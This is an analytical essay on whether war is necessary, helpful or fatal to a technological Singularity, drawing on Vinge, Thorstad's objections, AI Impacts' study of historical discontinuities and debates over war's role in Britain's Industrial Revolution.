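Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first piece in print on the Singularity. Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, reproduces the page. Vinge wrote that once we create minds greater than our own, the world will pass beyond our understanding. He concluded that novelists who set a story more than a century ahead need a nuclear war in between to keep that world intelligible.

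War here prevents a Singularity rather than triggering one. The remark is about plots, and novelists have other ways around the problem. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* mentions Frank Herbert's *Dune*, set in a society that has banned thinking machines, and Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime*, whose characters skip over the Singularity in suspended time. But Vinge held much the same view about the real world. When an interviewer asked him in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* what might prevent the Singularity, he began with physical disasters and called nuclear war between states the most likely existential threat. He thought governments would find the Singularity very hard to block, "except for their power to blow up the world".

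In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) discussed two ways the Singularity might fail to happen. One was catastrophe. The other was that software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware, so each tenfold improvement in computers would add the same fixed amount to what programs could do. He still called the Singularity the most likely future that didn't involve a catastrophe.

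Two years later, Vinge (2007) described the second kind of failure in more detail in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. In a future he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", large software projects keep failing. Customers then stop wanting better hardware, because nobody can write programs that use it. Manufacturers slow down, and research on new materials stagnates, partly because it needed the faster computers. This is Good's feedback in reverse, and it can start without a war. Vinge thought that, if civilisation survived the century, a cycle of disasters and recoveries was more plausible than a long golden age.

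He still thought military competition could be useful. In his 2005 talk he imagined a "hard takeoff", a Singularity that takes perhaps less than a hundred hours, as the side effect of an innocent experiment, a marketing coup, or the climax of an arms race. Rockets, like Ruttan's reactors, cost a great deal before they are much use, and in 2007 he said with regret that an arms race might be the most likely route to cheap spaceflight.

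In *Why the West Rules—for Now* (2010), the historian Ian Morris scores societies on energy use, city size, information handling and military power. The leading region scored about 900 points in 2000, after some fifteen thousand years of development. If the twentieth-century trend continues, the score will pass 5,000 in 2103. Morris expects such a rise to lead to either a Singularity or what he calls Nightfall, after Isaac Asimov's story about a civilisation that burns its cities when darkness falls. Nuclear war is one of the main possible causes of Nightfall, along with famine, disease, mass migration and climate change.

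The choice depends heavily on extending a curve that Morris built himself, and a quarter of the index measures the ability to fight, so better weapons count as progress. It also leaves out Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, in which neither outcome happens and progress levels off. Morris takes a more favourable view of past wars, arguing in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014) that over thousands of years they produced larger and safer states. The two books are compatible, because war could have helped create the societies that now do research and still be capable of wrecking them.

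### Three toy models

Whether a war could be necessary, helpful or fatal depends on how technology grows, and three simple equations lead to three different answers. In each, A is the level of technology, starting at 1, and k is 0.02 a year. In the last, c is a threshold, set here at 2. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Growth of A per year | With no war | If k doubles for five years | If a war in year 10 destroys a fifth of A |
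|---|---|---|---|
| kA² | Infinite in year 50 | Infinite in year 45 | Infinite in year 60 |
| kA | Grows at 2% for ever | About 10.5% higher for good | 20% lower for good |
| kA(A − c) | Shrinks | Shrinks faster | Shrinks, from a lower level |

The top equation is the φ = 2 case from Sandberg's model of knowledge, so its growth rate, kA, starts at 2% and rises as technology improves. A becomes infinite when 1/A reaches zero. The rate of change of 1/A is −(dA/dt)/A² = −kA²/A² = −k, so 1/A starts at 1, falls by 0.02 a year and reaches zero after fifty years.

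If a war doubles k for five years, 1/A falls by 0.04 a year during that time, or 0.2 in total. The remaining 0.8 takes forty years at the normal rate, so 1/A reaches zero after 45 years instead of 50. If a war instead leaves k unchanged but destroys a fifth of A in year 10, it delays the end point by ten years. By year 10, 1/A has fallen to 0.8, so A is 1.25, and losing a fifth returns it to its starting value of 1. Growth then takes another fifty years, until year 60.

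A real war would probably both raise k and destroy part of A. Suppose k is twice as high from year 5 to year 10, and the war then destroys a fifth of A. 1/A falls from 0.9 to 0.7 during the war, and the destruction then raises it to 0.875. That leaves almost 44 more years, so A becomes infinite shortly before year 54, nearly four years later than it would have without the war. Destroying one-eighth of A would have exactly cancelled the gain from faster research. The same loss matters less later on. In year 40, losing a fifth of A delays the result by only two and a half years.

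As Sandberg explains, the economist Michael Kremer gave a reason to believe in an equation like this. Better technology feeds more people, and more people have more ideas, so technology and population growth speed each other up. Kremer found that for most of history, the population grew faster the larger it was. It hasn't fitted this pattern since about 1970.

In the middle row, A always grows at rate k, whatever its level. If a war raises growth from 2% to 4% for five years, A ends up e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as large as it would have been without the war. Growth then returns to 2%, so the war brings a one-time gain equal to five years of normal progress. A does not explode with or without the war. Destroying a fifth of A sets it back permanently by about eleven years.

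The bottom equation has a threshold, c. It could describe a research field that loses knowledge as people retire and laboratories close, and replaces it only if the field's size, A, is above c. The growth rate is k(A − c), so the field shrinks whenever A is below c. If k is 0.02, A is 1 and c is 2, the field shrinks by 2% a year, and the percentage lost each year rises as the field gets smaller. Doubling k doubles the rate of decline, because k multiplies losses as well as gains.

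The field needs something that lifts A above 2. If a push raises A only to 1.9, A sinks back. After a push to 2.2, A grows by 0.4% a year at first, then faster and faster. The time until A becomes infinite can be calculated from the quantity 1 − c/A, which reaches 1 at that point. This quantity's yearly change is c(dA/dt)/A², which equals kc times the quantity itself, so it grows at a steady 4% a year. With A at 2.2, it starts at 1/11 and takes about sixty years to reach 1. With A at 2.5, it starts at 1/5 and takes about forty.

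A push is necessary here, but the equation doesn't specify its source. It could come from a health agency, a wealthy individual or a lucky discovery as well as from an army. Vinge may have had a similar idea in 1993, when he compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off. This equation is also the only one of the three in which a single loss can permanently prevent the explosion. If a field has reached 2.2 and a war destroys a fifth of it, A falls to 1.76 and then shrinks towards zero. In the top equation, any loss short of total destruction only delays the explosion.

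The threshold equation can't describe technology as a whole, which has been growing for centuries and so must already be above any such threshold. It could describe a single field, such as nuclear reactors or machines that improve machines, but even then growth elsewhere should eventually help. Suppose a project would cost 1% of a country's yearly output, and voters in peacetime won't spend more than a quarter of 1% on it. If the economy grows by 2% a year and the project gets no more expensive, the economy will quadruple in about seventy years, and the project will become affordable without a war, though after a very long delay. A war would be strictly necessary only if the project's cost kept rising as fast as the economy, or if growth elsewhere stopped.

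### Thorstad's objection

All this assumes that runaway growth is possible. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are. He is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

He first argues that anyone who predicts a long run of very fast growth needs strong evidence, because such growth usually stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve like the one in the top row of the table to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population did grow fast for a while, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

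Ideas also get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new US-approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued over those years only because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad thinks machine researchers won't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

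Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't go any faster, the whole job is only ten times faster. Even if machines could design better chips in seconds, the chips couldn't be made until someone had mined the materials and built the factory. Physical limits matter too, since the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times the width of an atom.

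Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Linear gains from exponential increases in computing power are close to the logarithmic law that Vinge suggested in 2005 as a way for the Singularity to fail.

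Thorstad finds the philosophers' case too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that a modest difference between Turing and an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

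Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who models the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Bostrom gives reasons why the difficulty might stay low, such as that a machine that had learned from a small library could learn from a huge one. Thorstad accepts that quick gains like this would occur at first, but sees no reason to think they would continue for long.

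Defenders have several possible replies, mostly from work older than his paper. One is that growth can run away even if ideas get steadily harder to find, because the number of researchers can grow too. Suppose the first doubling of machine ability takes a year, and each further doubling takes three times as much work as the one before. If each doubling also lets the machines do four times as much research per year, the second doubling takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes four years. If each doubling only lets them do twice as much, the second takes eighteen months and progress keeps slowing down. Yudkowsky studies these returns on reinvested intelligence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and calls the question an open problem.

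Hanson's work suggests another reply. In a model that Sandberg reviews, machines become cheap enough to replace human workers, and the economy then grows at least ten times as fast, doubling in months. Much of the effect arises because factories can make machine workers as fast as people want them, while humans have to grow up. Hanson doesn't assume that a faster economy speeds up technical progress, but he does assume that computers keep getting cheaper faster than other goods, which Thorstad would dispute. Growth like that would count as a Singularity in the sense of a pace that the past doesn't predict, even if no machine were ever a thousand times cleverer than a human.

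Some of Thorstad's measures are also less damaging than they look. Every 400-point gain in a chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating the same opponent. Whether we call that progress linear or exponential depends on which number we think measures intelligence. Measured AI progress since he wrote is also more direct evidence than a count of transistors.

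I think Thorstad is right that nobody has shown the growth would last through many rounds of self-improvement. The replies only show that it could. But his doubts don't much help the case for a wartime trigger. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a five-year burst of spending uses up the easier ones sooner and leaves the rest as hard as before. Sustaining Moore's law took more and more research for over forty years. The Cold War lasted about that long, so a standing threat could in principle keep the money coming. That is closer to what Ruttan had in mind than a single great war is.

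## How many of history's abrupt technical jumps came from war

If technology needs wars to move quickly, most of its biggest sudden advances should have come from wars. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for such advances in the past to help assess whether artificial intelligence might improve abruptly. By 2020 it had examined 38 technical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace. Three of the ten were weapons, and only two happened during a world war.

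### How to measure a jump

A discontinuity is a sudden jump on a technical measure, and its size is the number of years by which it came ahead of the earlier trend. To calculate it, the researchers first decided how the trend had been growing, usually by a fixed amount each year (linear growth) or by a fixed percentage (exponential growth). They then worked out how long the new advance would have taken at the earlier pace and subtracted the time it actually took. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, something new reaches 800. At the earlier pace, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years.

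The researchers called a jump "moderate" if it equalled ten to a hundred years of progress and "large" if it equalled more. But a large jump isn't always surprising, because almost any new record can land far from the curve when the early data are sparse or erratic. So a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, and only those that did count as "robust". Columbus's second Atlantic crossing, in 1493, counts as a jump of 1,465 years in travel speed, but it isn't robust because the trend before it has just two points, almost five centuries apart.

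Explosives show how the method works on an exponential trend. The measure is how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of the explosive. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so explosives had been doubling in power about every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings, so nuclear weapons brought some 5,600 years of progress at the old pace all at once.

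AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a higher figure, about 7,000 years, because it uses less rounded numbers. It starts with gunpowder in the year 800 and ends with the strongest chemical explosive of 1942, which scored 1.85. That makes the doubling time before nuclear weapons about 605 years instead of 500. If progress were linear instead, at 1.5 points per thousand years, another 4,498 points would take about three million years. The size of the jump in years therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, but no plausible curve makes it small.

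The choice of measure matters even more, because the atomic bomb was an enormous advance in explosive power per kilogram but possibly not in power per dollar. The group roughly estimates that TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 2014 dollars, while building one more early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if we spread the whole cost of the project over the first nine bombs. The TNT price leaves out the rest of an ordinary bomb, so this comparison makes the atomic bomb look relatively more expensive than it was.

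### The ten events

| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years | Connection with war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Civilian |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 | Civilian |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Civilian |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | Civilian |
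| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of an object | 227 | Weapon, in wartime |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 | Modified bomber, civilian prize |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 | Civilian |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | Weapon, in wartime |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Weapon, in peacetime |
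| Ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | Civilian |

AI Impacts did not sort the events by their connection with war. The last column is a new classification, and some of it is debatable. For example, the Royal Navy's HMS *Agamemnon* laid part of the first telegraph cable.

The 1919 flight is the hardest to classify. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had offered a large prize for the first non-stop Atlantic crossing, but the contest stopped during the First World War. After the war, several teams prepared to fly, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown won in a modified bomber. So the war helped produce the aircraft but also delayed the attempt. If we count the flight as a product of war, the total is four out of ten.

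The missile was the Soviet R-7, which flew successfully in August 1957. No great war was under way, but the Soviet Union was preparing for one, so the R-7 fits Ruttan's view that the threat of war can be enough.

The study's five robust moderate jumps also include both military and civilian projects. HMS *Warrior* (1860) was a warship, though Britain built it in peacetime. The Eiffel Tower (1889) and the Burj Khalifa (2009) were civilian. The other two fall in between. The Fairey Delta 2, an experimental British jet, set an airspeed record in 1956. In October 1957 the scientist Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and shaped charges (focused explosives like those in anti-tank weapons) to fire small pellets towards the sun. Altogether, four of the fifteen events were weapons or warships, eight were civilian and three were in between.

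Great wars are rare, so even two wartime jumps may be a lot. The two world wars lasted a little over ten years in total. The study found six large, robust jumps between 1900 and 2019. If they had fallen at random, we would expect about half of one during the wars, but two occurred during them. The chance of getting at least two by luck is about 9%, or about 18% if we include the three moderate jumps since 1900. This is weak evidence that jumps come more often in wartime.

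The result is similar without the test for robustness. Of the 29 events that produced a large jump on any trend, clear or not, four came from the world wars. They were the Paris Gun, the bomb, Germany's V-2 rocket in 1942, and the argon flash, an explosive light source that came out of the American bomb project in 1943.

### How the researchers chose the trends

The 38 trends are not a fair sample of technology, because the group looked for abrupt changes. It collected around ninety suggestions from friends, readers and online questions, offered a bounty for more, and searched for images of graphs with sudden rises. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and the group treats this share only as a loose upper limit for similar trends.

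A separate count suggests that the true share is much lower. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* looked at fifty technologies and found twelve with a big jump. If a third of these survive closer study, as the post assumes, about four of the fifty had large, robust jumps. Someone who replied with a description of how AI Impacts had filtered its cases thought that even four might be too many.

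It is harder to say how the selection affects the share that came from war. People asked for sudden advances will probably think of the atomic bomb, which would make war look more important. The group also chose several military measures, such as the size of British warships and the speed of delivering a weapon. But it studied buildings, bridges and ocean crossings at length too, which could make war look less important, since war is unlikely to produce the tallest building. Grace would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events. Only three of the ten are weapons, so even a correction that small could change war's share considerably.

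In *Discontinuous Progress*, Sempere separately studied how long it takes to travel around the world and found jumps in 1586 (explorers who followed the first two voyages), 1870 (liners and trains), 1931 (aircraft) and 1961 (Yuri Gagarin's space flight). None happened during a world war, although Gagarin's rocket descended from the R-7 missile.

The method would also miss a war that sped up steady progress. If a war doubles the pace of a steady trend for five years, the trend ends up only five years ahead, which is too little to count even as a moderate jump. Several of the delays in Ruttan's imagined history of computing are longer than ten years, but they would be spread over decades, and no single product would stand out. So the small number of wartime jumps is evidence against the idea that wars produce most great leaps, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they speed up ordinary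 progress.

The group expected penicillin to produce a jump in the treatment of syphilis but found none. American deaths from the disease were already falling steeply, and they fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. But the drug was much less unpleasant to take than earlier treatments, an improvement that may not show up in death counts.

### What produced the jumps

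New physics explains the sizes of two jumps. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, so even a crude nuclear weapon was bound to be far above the old trend. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. By the early 1980s the record temperature for this was about 23 kelvin (23 degrees above absolute zero), and physicists thought theory ruled out anything above about 30. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the following year. War had no direct part in the superconductor discoveries, and fission was also discovered before the Second World War.

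In other cases a smooth trend produced a jump when it passed a threshold. An aircraft cannot set a record for crossing the Atlantic until it has the range to cross it, however fast it is. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. By the time aircraft had the range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, and the crossing record jumped in a single day to reflect sixteen years of gradual improvement in aircraft.

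The threshold for missiles was even sharper. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so to go far it has to go fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance

R = v²/g

where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Its horizontal speed is v/√2, which equals √(gR/2). The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometres, so the missile needs a horizontal speed of about 3,570 metres per second, or nearly 7,000 knots. The previous record, by an airliner in 1945, was 288 knots. To avoid a large jump, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates, the first missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots. At that speed it would have fallen into the sea within 300 kilometres.

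Grace points out that anyone who compared the trends for rockets and aircraft could have predicted a jump like this. The thresholds were probably reached sooner because of war and the threat of war, since armies paid for bombers and long-range rockets. But the jump in speed would have appeared whenever someone first sent a missile across the ocean, whether in 1957 or in 1980.

War most obviously supplies a sudden rise in spending, and the atomic bomb is the clearest example. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States tried to build one almost as soon as it realised it could. No long period of smaller budgets and weaker nuclear weapons came first, so the whole gain arrived at once. The late discovery of fission, as well as the money, therefore contributed to the abruptness.

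The size of the jump is almost no evidence of how much the war sped up the bomb's development. If a peacetime project had built the same weapon in 1965, with no improvement in chemical explosives since 1942, the old trend would have had twenty more years to run, and the jump would have been about 6,780 years instead of 6,800. A discontinuity compares a new technology with the old ones. Measuring the war's effect requires a separate estimate of how much later the bomb would have arrived without the war.

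War also creates demand for things that nobody would otherwise want. The Paris Gun could bombard Paris from 75 miles away, but its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. If so, the war produced a record range without much new technology.

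Determined individuals produced similar results in peacetime. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because he thought it was a good idea. Its cargo holds were never full, and it lost money for years. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay an Atlantic telegraph cable between 1857 and 1866, putting in his own money and forming new companies after failures. The first working cable failed after about a month. The public lost confidence, and it took Field until 1864 to raise the capital for another attempt. His persistence may have brought fast communication across the Atlantic forward by years.

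Demand and a better idea were enough to produce the George Washington Bridge, without an army or a lone enthusiast. The bridge was very valuable to many people because it connected New York with New Jersey. Its engineer, Othmar Ammann, relied on a new theory that a long deck could be much thinner than usual because its own weight would steady it.

War seems good at supplying money and unusual demand, and it can push machines towards a threshold. Peacetime also did each of these at least once, though no civilian project on the list had a rise in spending like the one behind the bomb. Ruttan's argument about very expensive technologies could therefore still be right, but only that one case supports it.

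### Jumps and faster growth

A Singularity requires growth to stay faster after the jump, and some of the trends did speed up. Grace found a sharp change of pace in fifteen of them, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors went from rising 0.41 kelvin a year to rising 5.7 kelvin a year, and reached about 125 kelvin by 1988. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles an hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 afterwards, in data that end in 1976.

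The Paris Gun had no such effect. It fired a shell 42 kilometres high, when the previous record was about 17, and nothing went higher until the V-2 in October 1942. The Germans dismantled their guns at the end of the war. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018), the Treaty of Versailles banned such guns, and in the 1930s the German army became interested in rockets as a replacement. The ban therefore helped to start the work that led to the V-2.

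Nuclear weapons improved quickly after 1945. Within ten years the United States had an artillery shell about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But it doesn't follow that anything other than weapons improved faster.

The jumps were mostly in measures that matter less to the economy. The researchers classed sixteen of their trends as features of products, such as the size of a ship, which are useful but not the main purpose of the work. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, including moderate and non-robust ones, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. For example, the first telegraph cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it took sixteen hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A broader measure of telecommunications, the amount of information multiplied by the distance it travels, rose smoothly from 1840 to 2015. On average,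 only about 14% of the progress in a trend came from large, robust jumps.

One of the trends, the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships, followed a curve with its own singularity. It would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, much like the population curve that von Foerster fitted a century later. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern*'s 400-year jump shrinks to 11 to 13 years. Ship size did not keep following the curve, and on many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

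## Whether war started the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the closest precedent for a Singularity because it is the best-documented case of economic growth speeding up and staying faster. If a war started it, a Singularity might need one too.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, uses the term "growth modes" for the long periods of steady growth he found in world output. He fitted two models to 54 estimates of output, most of which the economist Brad De Long had derived from population figures. The simpler model adds several exponential curves together. The model Hanson prefers also allows a new mode to help the old one along or displace it.

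| Mode | Doubling time, simple version | Largest from | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (No clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson thinks the odd 58-year growth mode appears only because a model that simply adds the modes together can't otherwise reproduce such a slow transition. Farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly, since both needed the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the switch was gradual, and in the preferred version of the model industry doesn't become the larger part of the economy until 2020. A change that takes nearly three centuries is hard to attribute to any one war.

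A new mode of growth also begins long before it noticeably affects total output. Suppose an old economy produces 100 units a year and doubles every 900 years, while a new sector produces 1 unit a year and doubles every 15. The new sector needs about a century to catch up, so whatever started it happened long before most people noticed faster growth.

War plays no part in Hanson's explanation of these changes. His simplest explanation is scale. A faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a bigger economy may have more chances to discover one. He also noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output in 1750 took around a century to double. He considered this weak evidence that the new sector was a network of specialists who shared what they knew.

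If the pattern continues, output in the next growth mode would double every one to two and a half weeks under his preferred version. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expected the economy to switch within a century or so to doubling every month or faster, with the switch taking less than five years. He was extrapolating from only three earlier transitions, the first from primates to human hunters.

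Other people doubt that there were separate modes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes world growth as super-exponential, meaning the economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. On that view, the Industrial Revolution continued an old acceleration and needed no trigger. Hanson found that the simplest curve of this type fitted his data much worse than his own curves did, with an average error of 10% against 1.7%. But his curves have more adjustable numbers, which makes a good fit easier to get.

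### Cannon and steam engines

The usual example of war helping the Industrial Revolution is John Wilkinson's method of boring cannon. Wilkinson bored the cylinders for James Watt's steam engines, the parts that had to be accurate. Ruttan mistakenly says that Watt turned to Wilkinson to bore the condensers.

In the engine that Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712, steam filled a cylinder under a piston, cold water condensed the steam, and air pressure pushed the piston down. Heating and cooling the cylinder at every stroke wasted a lot of fuel. Watt patented an improvement in 1769 that condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. But Newcomen's engines sealed the gap around the piston with a layer of water, which would have cooled Watt's cylinder. Watt therefore needed a much rounder cylinder that fit the piston more tightly, and for several years nobody could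 make him one.

In 1774 Wilkinson patented a way of making cannon by casting the gun solid and rotating it against a cutting tool. A cannon is closed at one end, so the bar that holds the cutter can enter only from the other. Around 1775 he built a different machine for steam cylinders. Because these are open at both ends, the bar could run right through and be supported at each end, which kept it from sagging. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported in 1776 that a fifty-inch cylinder was nowhere out by more than the thickness of an old shilling.

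The cannon trade gave Wilkinson experience and a well-equipped ironworks, but he built the crucial boring machine for a civilian product. He also wanted the engine for his own ironworks, and one of Watt's first two full-size engines blew air into his furnaces. Mines had been buying Newcomen engines for sixty years, so ironmasters already had a commercial reason to bore better cylinders. Without the cannon trade, Watt would probably have waited a few more years for one.

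The historian Priya Satia makes a much broader claim in her book *Empire of Guns* (2018). She writes in *Featured Faculty Research* that the state's mass buying for war was critical to the rise of modern industry and finance, and that even Boulton and Watt were government contractors who dealt with gunmakers. Her research began with Samuel Galton II, a Quaker gunmaker in Birmingham. According to Stanford News' *Great Britain’s need for guns, war supplies drove 18th-century industrialism*, the local Quakers told his family in 1795 to stop making guns or leave the congregation. Galton replied that every industrial job in the city contributed to war in some way, including making the army's buttons.

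Galton's defence is good evidence that the army bought from many trades, but not of how much those trades depended on it, and he had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Cotton, the fastest-growing industry, sold mostly to civilians. Birmingham's gunmakers kept working largely by hand, and in the 1850s the British government had to buy machinery from the United States, where the armories had developed it. If military orders were enough to mechanise an industry, gunmaking should have been among the first.

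In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman looks at rivalry between states instead of contracts, and compares European warfare to a tournament. Rulers fought often for prizes such as territory and glory, and faced similar political difficulty in raising money, so each had a reason to spend heavily on beating the others. They all relied on gunpowder weapons, which could still be improved a great deal, and they could copy each other's advances. Hoffman's theory explains why guns got better and cheaper in Europe over several centuries. But France and Spain had competed for as long as Britain, so the theory can't explain why industry took off in Britain first, or why it did so in the late eighteenth century.

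### The wars with France

Britain fought France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815, in the middle of the Industrial Revolution. O'Brien (2011), in *The Contributions of Warfare with Revolutionary and Napoleonic France*, argues that on balance these wars helped British industry. During the wars, government spending, excluding interest on debt, rose from about 6% of national income to over 22%, and the forces Parliament paid for grew from about 75,000 men to more than half a million.

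O'Brien credits few inventions to the wars, though they lasted 22 years. His British examples are canned food, metal water tanks for ships, and machines for baking biscuits and making pulley blocks for naval rigging. The most impressive is Marc Brunel's pulley-block machinery, which let ten unskilled men do the work of 110 skilled ones.

The clearest effect was on coal and iron. Before the war, Britain imported much of its timber and bar iron from the Baltic. The war made shipping dangerous and expensive, the government doubled the duty on Russian and Swedish bar iron, and by 1808–11 a load of Baltic timber cost four to five times its pre-war price. British producers filled the gap. Output of pig iron (crude iron from the furnace) rose about three and a half times, iron imports fell from about 43% of consumption to 6%, and coal output may have doubled. As O'Brien says, the change from charcoal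 to coal had begun before the war, so the war sped it up rather than starting it.

O'Brien accepts that the war slowed overall growth while it lasted. Industrial output grew by 1.8% a year in the 1780s, very slightly more slowly from then until 1811, and then by 2.8% a year in the next decade and 3.6% in the one after. He thinks growth sped up because industry was using the capacity and overseas markets it had gained during the war. But the figures would also fit an economy recovering once the government stopped taking so much of its money.

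The two biggest benefits O'Brien identifies are that Britain avoided a French invasion and gained command of the seas. Avoiding invasion is a benefit of winning a war that is already happening, so it is little evidence of whether Britain would have industrialised faster in peace. O'Brien considers a peaceful Europe too unrealistic to be a useful comparison, but we need that comparison to find out whether war was necessary. Command of the seas brought Britain trade at the expense of its rivals. This could help explain why industry grew in Britain instead of France or the Netherlands, but it need not have made industry arrive any earlier in the world as a whole.

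### What the borrowing cost

The economic historian Jeffrey Williamson thought Britain's wars with France held the Industrial Revolution back. In *Why Was British Growth So Slow During the Industrial Revolution?* (1984), he blamed the surprisingly slow growth from the 1760s to the 1820s on the government's huge war debts. Savers who bought government bonds had less to lend to builders and manufacturers. By O'Brien's figures, the state borrowed about £20 million a year in the 1790s, nearly as much as the £22 million of net private investment.

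Clark, in *Debt, Deficits, and Crowding Out*, estimates that if each pound of debt displaced about a pound of private capital, British output in the 1820s was up to 20% lower as a result. With growth of 1.5% a year, a 20% loss amounts to about fifteen years of progress. The counterfactual delay, as defined for wartime inventions, would then be minus fifteen years, meaning that Britain would have reached the same output about fifteen years earlier without the debt.

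Clark doubts that the loss was nearly that large. If war borrowing had left the country short of houses, rents would have risen faster than house prices, making it more profitable to own a house. He estimates that in about 1820 a 10% fall in housing would have required interest rates to rise by half to one percentage point. He collected the returns that English charities earned on land, houses and loans between 1725 and 1839, and found that they barely rose with government borrowing. Earlier, Joel Mokyr and Larry Neal had pointed out that foreign and Irish investors held much of the debt, so a good part of the money didn't come from British savers and the borrowing might have done less harm than Williamson thought.

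Temin and Voth (2005), in *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution*, object that interest rates are the wrong measure. The law capped interest on private loans at 5%, so when money was scarce, banks refused loans instead of charging more. In 1759, for example, Hoare's Bank told a customer that it was lending to nobody because its depositors were moving their money into government stock. Temin and Voth used the bank's records and concluded that war borrowing reduced private lending. Their objection is strong against evidence from loan interest, but weaker against Clark's figures for returns on land and houses, which the law didn't cap.

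Voth later argued that government borrowing may have helped industry. In *Debt Miracle* (2015), a summary published on Naked Capitalism, he and Jaume Ventura accept that the borrowing slowed investment at first, but argue that landowners who bought bonds put less money into farm improvements that earned very little. Farms then needed fewer workers, wages stayed low, and manufacturers made higher profits, which they invested in new industries.

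If Ventura and Voth are right, war debt sped up industrialisation by making up for bad financial markets, and better banks might have done the same in peacetime. War's net effect is uncertain, but Williamson's figure of fifteen years looks like an upper limit on the damage.

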